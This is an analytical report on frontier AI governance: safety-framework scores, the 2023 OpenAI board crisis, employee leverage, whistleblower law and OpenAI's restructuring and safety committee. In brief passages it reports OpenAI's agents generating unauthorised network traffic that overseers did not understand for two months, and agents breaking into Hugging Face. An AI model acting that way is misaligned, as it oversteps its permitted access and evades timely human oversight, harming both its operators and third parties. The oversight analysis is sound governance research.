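The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This finding reveals more about power than most of the grades do, because it shows that the companies could release themselves from their own rules.

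Scorers disagree about which companies are better governed. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16% for governance, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The Future of Life Institute ranked them in the opposite order, giving Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Overall scores also differ. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while the framework study gave them 20% and 21%, respectively.

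Some of these gaps are too small to matter, and the assessments date from different times. But Stelling and colleagues also point to a real difference in method. They gave credit only for what a framework promised, whereas the broader scorecards also count work such as safety research and reports on individual models. Google DeepMind lost marks for vague wording, because version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that might review a decision and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may have carried on as before, so a lower score does not necessarily mean anyone lost power.

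### Asking who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to asking who would prevail in a disagreement. They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, restrict or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. OpenAI has technical control in that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but whether anyone could order this against the chief executive's wishes is a question of institutional control.

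They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation can refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens if AI systems develop new AI too quickly for people to check the work?

A developer could easily answer these questions with reassuring prose, so the authors specify what an answer must contain. It must name the person responsible for the decision, not just a committee or a job title, and give the date the arrangement took or will take effect. It must include a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done either.

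These requirements would expose many empty claims. A company that says "our board oversees safety" has not given a name, a date, a number or an example of anyone stopping something. But a company could meet every requirement and still have weak controls, because an honest admission that nobody has ever stopped anything counts as a proper answer. The standard makes a developer's arrangements easier to check, but readers must still judge how strong they are.

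To answer the question about speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two measurements for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to review it. An independent body would define beforehand what counts as a complete review. No particular ratio between the two times marks a danger point, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The developer would therefore also have to state which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

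OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why time matters. In May, its engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from its agents, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, nobody with the authority to stop the agents had a full account of why they should, and a stronger board alone would not have solved that problem.

The paper also proposes a named owner for every consequential decision and an outside supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, a power that, according to the paper, embedded evaluators lack. The proposal would proceed in stages, starting with voluntary publication, followed by contracts and then law. This order makes it easy for one company to begin, but publication alone gives nobody a new power. Disclosing that no outsider can stop a release makes a company more honest without constraining it further.

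### Fifty older mechanisms

To support their argument, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of saying no or checking a decision, including the football referee, the Roman tribunes' veto and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. They tagged each with the question it illustrates. Fourteen concern refusal from inside, thirteen checks from outside, ten the speed of checking and five the case for making answers public. The other eight illustrate the whole argument.

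The authors say that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. If true, this would be an encouraging precedent for a developer thinking of acting first. But their table gives each item a name, tags, a short description and a reference, with no column for how the mechanism began. It includes the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which needed both governments' agreement, and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which an international committee wrote.

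They chose the items to illustrate principles such as independent scrutiny and the ability to halt an action, so the collection is not a neutral sample of old institutions. They call it purely illustrative and say it is not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. They do not say whether a second person checked the tags. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

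The tags also do not distinguish checks that can block something from checks that can only influence it. Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges, gives opinions on proposed laws but cannot block them. It has the same tag for outside checks as the annual vehicle inspection, which can keep an unsafe car off the road. The shared tag hides this difference, though someone designing a supervisor for frontier developers would learn most from comparing the two.

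### One board committee on every map

Analysts' maps of these constraints imply quite different views of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Cihon and colleagues have no separate category for directors. Their survey discusses boards mainly under investors, as people whom shareholders can elect and replace, so it treats a risk committee as something investors can request. A group of investors including the investment manager Hermes asked Alphabet for a board committee on societal risks, but the attempt failed, partly because Alphabet's founders, who held a majority of the votes, did not support it. This account fits Alphabet well but OpenAI poorly, because a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors.

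OpenAI's committee scored 90% on the framework study's criteria, tying for the highest score with Naver, a South Korean internet company. But Naver's framework gives the final decision to its board or risk committee, whereas OpenAI's board can only reverse the chief executive's decisions. The two companies received the same score because both had clearly documented a board committee with a role in risk decisions.

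The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a single C for all four governance indicators. Readers cannot tell from that grade alone whether the committee raised or lowered it, or how the grade would change if OpenAI abolished the committee.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably find the committee's case incomplete. The committee has a known chair, but they want a person who answers for a particular decision. OpenAI could supply dates, but the committee's review of o1 gives no example of a stopped release. They might still be satisfied if OpenAI published how many releases the committee had delayed or changed, even if the number was zero.

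The committee can therefore score close to full marks in one analysis and fall short in another without either being wrong. Stelling and colleagues ask whether the company has promised oversight by such a body, while Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who has exercised it. Answering these questions does not settle whether the committee must agree to a release beforehand or can only intervene afterwards.

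### Paper and conduct

Analysts can read companies' safety frameworks, but they rarely see how a company behaves when safety conflicts with something it badly wants. They therefore have a strong reason to score documents, but doing so can miss the most important facts. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. The model's results on cyberattack tests also exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, released the month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

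Stelling and colleagues report these facts themselves and concede that their scores may be too high or too low, because a company may do less or more than it has written down. They also acknowledge that they score whether a practice is present and cannot judge its quality, so a company could score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Likewise, the grades in the *AI Safety Index* do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

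They mainly reply that companies should document these practices publicly. If a framework taken at face value describes inadequate risk management, that is a failing even if the staff do better in private. Some companies may avoid detailed promises for fear of liability, but the researchers see that exposure as part of what makes a framework useful. California's law, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

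They also defend ignoring other documents. Companies vary widely in how much they publish, so counting everything would favour the larger ones. A research paper may also describe something a company tried once and dropped, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. They publish the reasons for every score, so anyone who disagrees can find the relevant passage and argue for a different score.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of public accountability, because a regulator cannot hold a company to a promise it never made and customers cannot rely on one they have never seen. The defence is weaker if the scores are used to predict who would win an argument inside the company, because a committee may have excellent terms of reference but members who never disagree with the chief executive. The researchers acknowledge that scoring may also encourage companies to write impressive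 commitments to improve their reputation.

A company may even score lower because it has become more candid. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short, and explained why at length. If a company would have broken such a promise under pressure, withdrawing it lowers the company's score without changing how it would behave, but if the company would have kept the promise, the withdrawal is a real loss of protection. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which kind of company Anthropic was.

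Stelling and colleagues suggest that later work could compare commitments with practice through case studies, interviews and reports on individual models. Case studies have their own bias toward leaked disputes, since those are mostly what outsiders hear about. Contacts at AI companies told Cihon and colleagues that workers commonly raise ethical concerns in project meetings, but few of those conversations leave a public record. If some of them changed a decision before it reached an executive, the change would not appear in a framework or in news coverage.

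## OpenAI in November 2023 and the power of employees since

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. The dispute is unusually well documented for one inside an AI company, because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later sued Altman and the company, and several of the people involved gave sworn testimony. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so its verdict does not settle whose account of the dismissal is right.

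### The five days

In November 2023, a charity called OpenAI, Inc. governed all of OpenAI's activities. Three of its six board members were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from that month, a majority of the directors could add or remove a director, and the board answered only to itself.

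For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman, but he thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with him, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025. Then several directors left the board in quick succession. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

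On the Friday, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had hindered their work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his place as chairman. The board expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit.

That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that his colleagues were much more supportive. The talks ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

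On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign too unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing capacity, had announced a new subsidiary for Altman and Brockman to run. OpenAI's employees published a letter saying that they might join the subsidiary and that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. In the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they said they would leave "imminently" unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated both men, and all its current members resigned.

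The number of signatures rose quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 of about 770, or 94%. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

Many employees also had money at stake. Press reports that autumn described a planned sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt.

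The employees' threat to resign worked without anyone carrying it out. The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman, and eight days later Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

### Who voted and who left

Later accounts often get the directors' roles wrong. A headline in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who helped to oust Altman, though the article itself describes Nadella's efforts to stabilise the company. Other reports give the impression that the whole board resigned. OpenAI's own statements are clearer.

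| Director | On 17 November 2023 | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted to dismiss Altman | Stayed on the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |
| Sam Altman | Lost his job and his seat | Returned as chief executive, and to the board in March 2024 |
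| Greg Brockman | Lost his seat, then quit | Returned as president, without a seat |

OpenAI did not publish a roll call, but the board had six members, so a majority required four votes. Altman and Brockman were the targets, so the other four directors almost certainly all agreed, which made Sutskever's vote essential. OpenAI's *Sam Altman returns as CEO* reports the departures, names Bret Taylor and Larry Summers as the two new directors, and announces a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft.

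California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports Altman's testimony that the old board itself fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. The staff did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a seat. The new directors commissioned an outside review of Altman's dismissal.

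### How far it was about safety

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected (OpenAI's *Review completed*).

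OpenAI has published only a summary of WilmerHale's review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. According to the summary, WilmerHale did conclude that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons.

Others describe the dismissal as a safety dispute. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) attributes it to safety concerns and says that investors' desire for profit then overrode them. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public.

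The complaints about Altman's honesty did involve safety. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's view of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed releases. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever had heard this only from Murati, and he later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board's review.

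Toner complained more broadly that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She told an interviewer that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). At the trial she cited a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

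The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the board could trust and supervise its chief executive. None of the evidence suggests that the directors dismissed him to stop a particular model. Still, a board cannot judge the safety of products without reliable information about them, and it has less control over later releases if it cannot enforce a decision to dismiss the chief executive.

### Why the board gave way

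On the Tuesday, the board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, because the other three directors could have outvoted Sutskever, who had changed sides. But keeping Altman out would have left them governing a company with almost no staff.

The employees' collective threat to leave probably decided the outcome. The directors could have replaced a few senior people, and had already appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but they could not replace some 700 employees who knew how OpenAI's models worked.

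Microsoft's offer made that threat believable. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had not demanded Altman's reinstatement, and that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and his staff if necessary. Without an employer ready to take everyone, the employees would have had to look for jobs separately, and some would have stayed. The board might have held out longer, though Altman could also have raised money for his own company.

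Microsoft's computing capacity mattered mainly because it made the company's offer to hire OpenAI's staff much more attractive. Researchers who moved there could expect to go on training large models, which few employers could have promised to so many people at once. Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's supply of computing power.

The effect of the employees' equity is harder to estimate. In their letter, they wrote about the directors' competence and OpenAI's mission, and their signatures don't show whether they acted out of loyalty to Altman or concern for the share sale. Sutskever, who by 2026 valued his stake at about $7 billion, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that Saturday. Fewer people might have signed without the pending sale, but the board would still have faced a revolt if even half the staff had been willing to leave.

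The board's silence was the easiest of these causes to avoid. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so the directors had prepared no explanation for them. Murati campaigned for Altman's return even though she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and later testified that Altman had sown distrust and at times deceived her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). If the directors had shown their evidence to her colleagues and to Shear, they might have kept enough support to negotiate better terms.

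Publishing the memo could also have backfired, because much of it was second-hand. Sutskever had not spoken to most of the people it named, and he did not know of any other director who had. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Toner's remark about the mission suggests that the board might also have resisted by accepting OpenAI's collapse, since the threat of collapse would not sway directors who preferred it to giving in. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work under an owner with no charitable mission. The collapse would then have ended the charity's control over the technology without stopping its development.

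Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. By the definitions used here, the board did change a decision against its owner's wishes, but only for five days. The employees were the stronger constraint, and they used their power to restore Altman as chief executive.

### Departures and exit agreements in 2024

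Staff who wanted more caution soon had a chance to test their own power. Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI systems, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had a new idea better suited to a new company.

OpenAI broke up the departing employees' team. Within weeks it announced the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The departures may have led OpenAI to create the committee sooner, but they did not save the team or give its former members a say over releases.

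OpenAI's exit agreements also made it expensive to speak out. Vox reported that month that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the equity he expected to forfeit was about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then told former staff it would not enforce the clause.

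An agreement like that does not need to be enforced to deter criticism. The employees with the most equity have often been there longest and know most about how the company made its decisions, so the clause gave the best-informed critics the most money to lose. It also protected the company from the board and regulators, who cannot act on what they never hear about.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly objected to such broad confidentiality terms (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They asked companies to allow criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had already created an anonymous hotline after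 the WilmerHale review, but a hotline does little for someone with a complaint about management if management receives the reports.

### A letter with more than 1,300 names

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading developers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

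SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By early August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Sutskever, who by then ran a rival company. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

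This letter had many more signatures than the one in 2023, but it put less pressure on any employer. The signatories made their request to the government and did not say what they would do if it refused. Some of them were the executives who decide on training and releases, so the letter also doesn't show what would happen if staff and executives disagreed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary.

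The letter may still have had some influence. Altman said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", though *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said this after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had shaken him. The letter also gave politicians evidence that many people who build these systems want a way to slow down. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, according to a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories (akrolsmir, 2026). Some employees evidently thought it unwise to sign openly, even though their own executives supported the request.

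### Resigning alone

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). He also urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

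Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. This makes his warning hard to dismiss as self-interested. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, but Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he had not told people what to do about the danger.

Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models almost three months after it lost one researcher, Coxon. He may have helped to change the public mood before then, but nothing links the decision to him. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises" (NE Herald's *'World in peril'*). His warning went well beyond AI and was even harder for the company to act on.

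A resignation can also make the company less cautious. Someone who leaves over safety loses access to internal evidence and can no longer object in meetings, while less worried colleagues stay. The effect is greatest in small safety teams, where only one or two people may know how to run an important test.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for employees to report a danger. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected staff at large AI developers who are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law, they can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The company may not retaliate against them for doing so, and its contracts may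 not forbid such reports.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and brief directors at least once a quarter. This could get a warning to directors even if an executive wanted to suppress it. However, the protection covers only some employees, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A pattern of smaller failures might not qualify. The law also doesn't specifically protect social media posts like Coxon's.

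Other protections depend on what is reported. California also protects employees more generally when they report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities. US securities law protects people who report possible violations to the market regulator, and staff at listed companies have further protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees who think a lawful release is reckless have much less protection. In 2025 US senators proposed a bill to protect people who report AI dangers even where no law has been broken.

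None of these laws gives an employee the right to stop a model, though an employee's report may reach a regulator or director who has that right.

### Why leaving together is different

Suppose a company can lose ten of its hundred engineers with little delay but cannot operate if sixty leave. An engineer who resigns alone to stop a release gains nothing, and loses a salary and perhaps some shares. The same engineer might resign if 59 others were sure to do so. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got that assurance from the rising number of signatures, and Microsoft's job offer meant they would lose less if too few of their colleagues resigned.

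Their demand was also unusually simple. A few directors could meet it within a day by reinstating two men, and everyone could see whether they had. Employees who ask the company to be safer have no comparably clear action to agree on, and executives can respond by creating a committee. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven had a better demand, to leave one contract, which Google could do at moderate cost. Workers can therefore force caution, at least when they ask for something specific that the company can give up without great loss.

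Stopping a frontier model would cost far more, and employees who walked out over it would have to decide where to go. Microsoft's job offer let OpenAI's staff threaten to leave without giving up the work they wanted to do. Employees who want that work to slow down would not achieve this by joining a competitor, and may speed it up there. Seven leaders who left OpenAI started Anthropic, which adopted different safety policies but also became a powerful rival to OpenAI.

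A stronger version of "Pacing the Frontier" might have committed its signatories to stop work on a named project once a certain number had signed. It would almost certainly have attracted fewer names, especially among executives. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 letter about military AI whose stated purpose was to let staff at rival companies know where the others stood, which suggests that they understand the need to coordinate.

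Automated AI research, the subject of the July letter, could eventually eliminate this power, because a company whose AI systems can do most of its research loses less when its researchers leave. Staff who want to remain able to refuse collectively have reason to secure formal rights while they are still hard to replace.

### The case for a formal voice

Employees often know about a problem before directors do, and the events of 2023 show how poorly that knowledge can reach the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the directors his concerns by disappearing email, and they acted on them without questioning most of the people he named. Weeks earlier, Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board over an article that praised Anthropic, and had at one point supported the idea. Directors whose seats are in question may hesitate to start a formal investigation.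 Both sides could have had a fairer hearing if employees had a standing right to bring evidence to a committee that excluded the chief executive.

Staff could also elect some of a developer's directors. In Germany, employees elect half the members of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. An elected director at an AI company would have access to board papers and could explain a decision to colleagues before rumours spread. If OpenAI's board had included one in 2023, it would probably have known that most of the staff would side with Altman.

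The main objection is that most of these employees own shares, or hope to. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit because their legal structures do not constrain stakeholders' power. OpenAI's staff were such stakeholders in 2023, whatever their motives. Anthropic's planned listing will make it easier for its employees to sell their shares, so a delayed release could directly affect their savings.

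A staff veto might therefore add little caution. On the ten-point scale used earlier, employees whose ideal release is an 8 would readily accept a chief executive's 9 if the alternative were no release. Equity does not determine everyone's views, since Coxon gave his up when he left, but most employees stayed, and a vote of all employees would include them.

A narrower right would avoid much of this problem. The people who run safety evaluations could elect a representative by secret ballot, who could require a board committee to review a release before it went ahead. The committee would still decide, so staff could not use the right to force a launch or protect their shares. Executives would lose some time and would have to respond to the evidence before a committee that could block the release. To make the right worth using, the company would also have to guarantee the representative's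 job and vested equity.

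## OpenAI's restructuring and the two state attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has a committee that can block a release, at least on paper. The committee kept this power through OpenAI's 2025 restructuring largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California refused to let the charity give up control.

### Why a state can supervise an AI company

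A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors sell its assets too cheaply or abandon its purpose, so American states make the attorney general responsible for doing so. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

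California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a law that gives him "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts" and that covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

The charity's most valuable asset was the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI had set up to raise money from investors, whose profits were capped. The charity's directors still controlled the subsidiary. They held that control for the public, so if they gave it up, either attorney general could ask a court to intervene. Neither official had a general power over AI models, so they could not have made Meta, which no charity controls, keep a safety committee.

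### From the first proposal to the final one

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The charity would have become a "significant" shareholder without control, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). They think OpenAI acted at least partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The charity would have been left to run "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", in OpenAI's words, quoted in Not For Private Gain.

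In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity. In mid-May, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. OpenAI had already announced that the charity would stay in control, a change it attributed to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

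The restructuring still removed the cap on profits, so each side got much of what it wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its exclusive right to supply them. The restructuring kept a committee that can delay a model, but OpenAI's new spending commitment makes delays more expensive.

### The terms of October 2025

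The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. It also held a 26% stake and received a right to more shares if the company's valuation reached a set level. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47%.

Those other shareholders have one power over the board, which is that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. If votes followed shares, Microsoft held more than a third of those votes on the October 2025 figures, so nobody could have reached two-thirds without it. The Foundation could also replace a removed director with someone just as unwelcome to investors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite".

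For safety and security issues, the company's charter replaces directors' usual balancing duty with a stricter rule: they must decide on the mission alone and, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule's weak point is the scope of "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly explained. If the company wanted to launch a cheaper model that was harder to monitor, whoever classified the decision as a commercial or safety matter would also choose which rule applied.

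Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI's safety and security actions. It can also require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

This is more power than the board has under the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring. If the approval right means the company needs the committee's agreement beforehand, the committee is a true veto player. In the earlier ten-point example, where the committee's ideal release was a 3, it could hold the chief executive to just under 6 instead of accepting an 8. But the memorandum requires only an approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the contract that creates the right was still secret in September 2026.

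| Change or decision | Whose agreement the company needs | Advance notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The committee, under its approval right | None |
| Changing the company's mission | The Foundation | 21 days |
| Selling control of the company | The Foundation | 21 days |
| Ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | The Foundation | 21 days |
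| Materially changing the committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Yes, but with no fixed period |
| Ending the memorandum | The attorney general | He must consent in writing |

### How the terms can be enforced

California's memorandum is a signed agreement, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information, and he reserved all his rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change that requires 21 days' notice. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with similar conditions.

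The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to ask a judge to stop a change or to persuade the Foundation to refuse it, but no power to veto it. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy for a breach.

OpenAI's agreement with California also does not require the company to notify the state before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Officials might therefore not learn of a safety incident until months later, unless OpenAI told them or the press reported it sooner.

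The Foundation's directors could also end the arrangement themselves. The Foundation keeps its approval rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets its board decide whether to give up those shares. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and require notice, and the directors would have to show that it served the mission.

The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed, because OpenAI needed them not to object and had investors waiting. To influence OpenAI now, they have to find a breach and act on it. Jennings says "a long and intensive negotiation" produced a structure that puts safety and security first. She had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, which suggests she did more than accept OpenAI's assurances.

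Critics doubted that the charity would use what she had won. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. When CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would keep the Foundation independent, the company did not reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Weissman's claim is hard to reconcile with the actions of the 2023 board, which tried to impose its judgement on the business but failed within days.

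### Who sits on the committee

The directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman joined Altman on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined the following month, according to Peters's *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*.

When OpenAI restructured, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sat on the company's board. The terms bar the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, from joining the board, but they let him observe its meetings and entitle him to the same information as its directors. He should therefore not have to rely on colleagues to learn what management has proposed.

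Directors who sit on both boards may have to review plans they have already supported. The mission-only rule binds them in both roles on safety issues, so the conflict is more practical than legal. A director who helped set a sales target may find it awkward to delay the product later. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

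On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and he later worked on AI evaluation for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone all remain on the committee, three of its five members still have a vote on the company's board.

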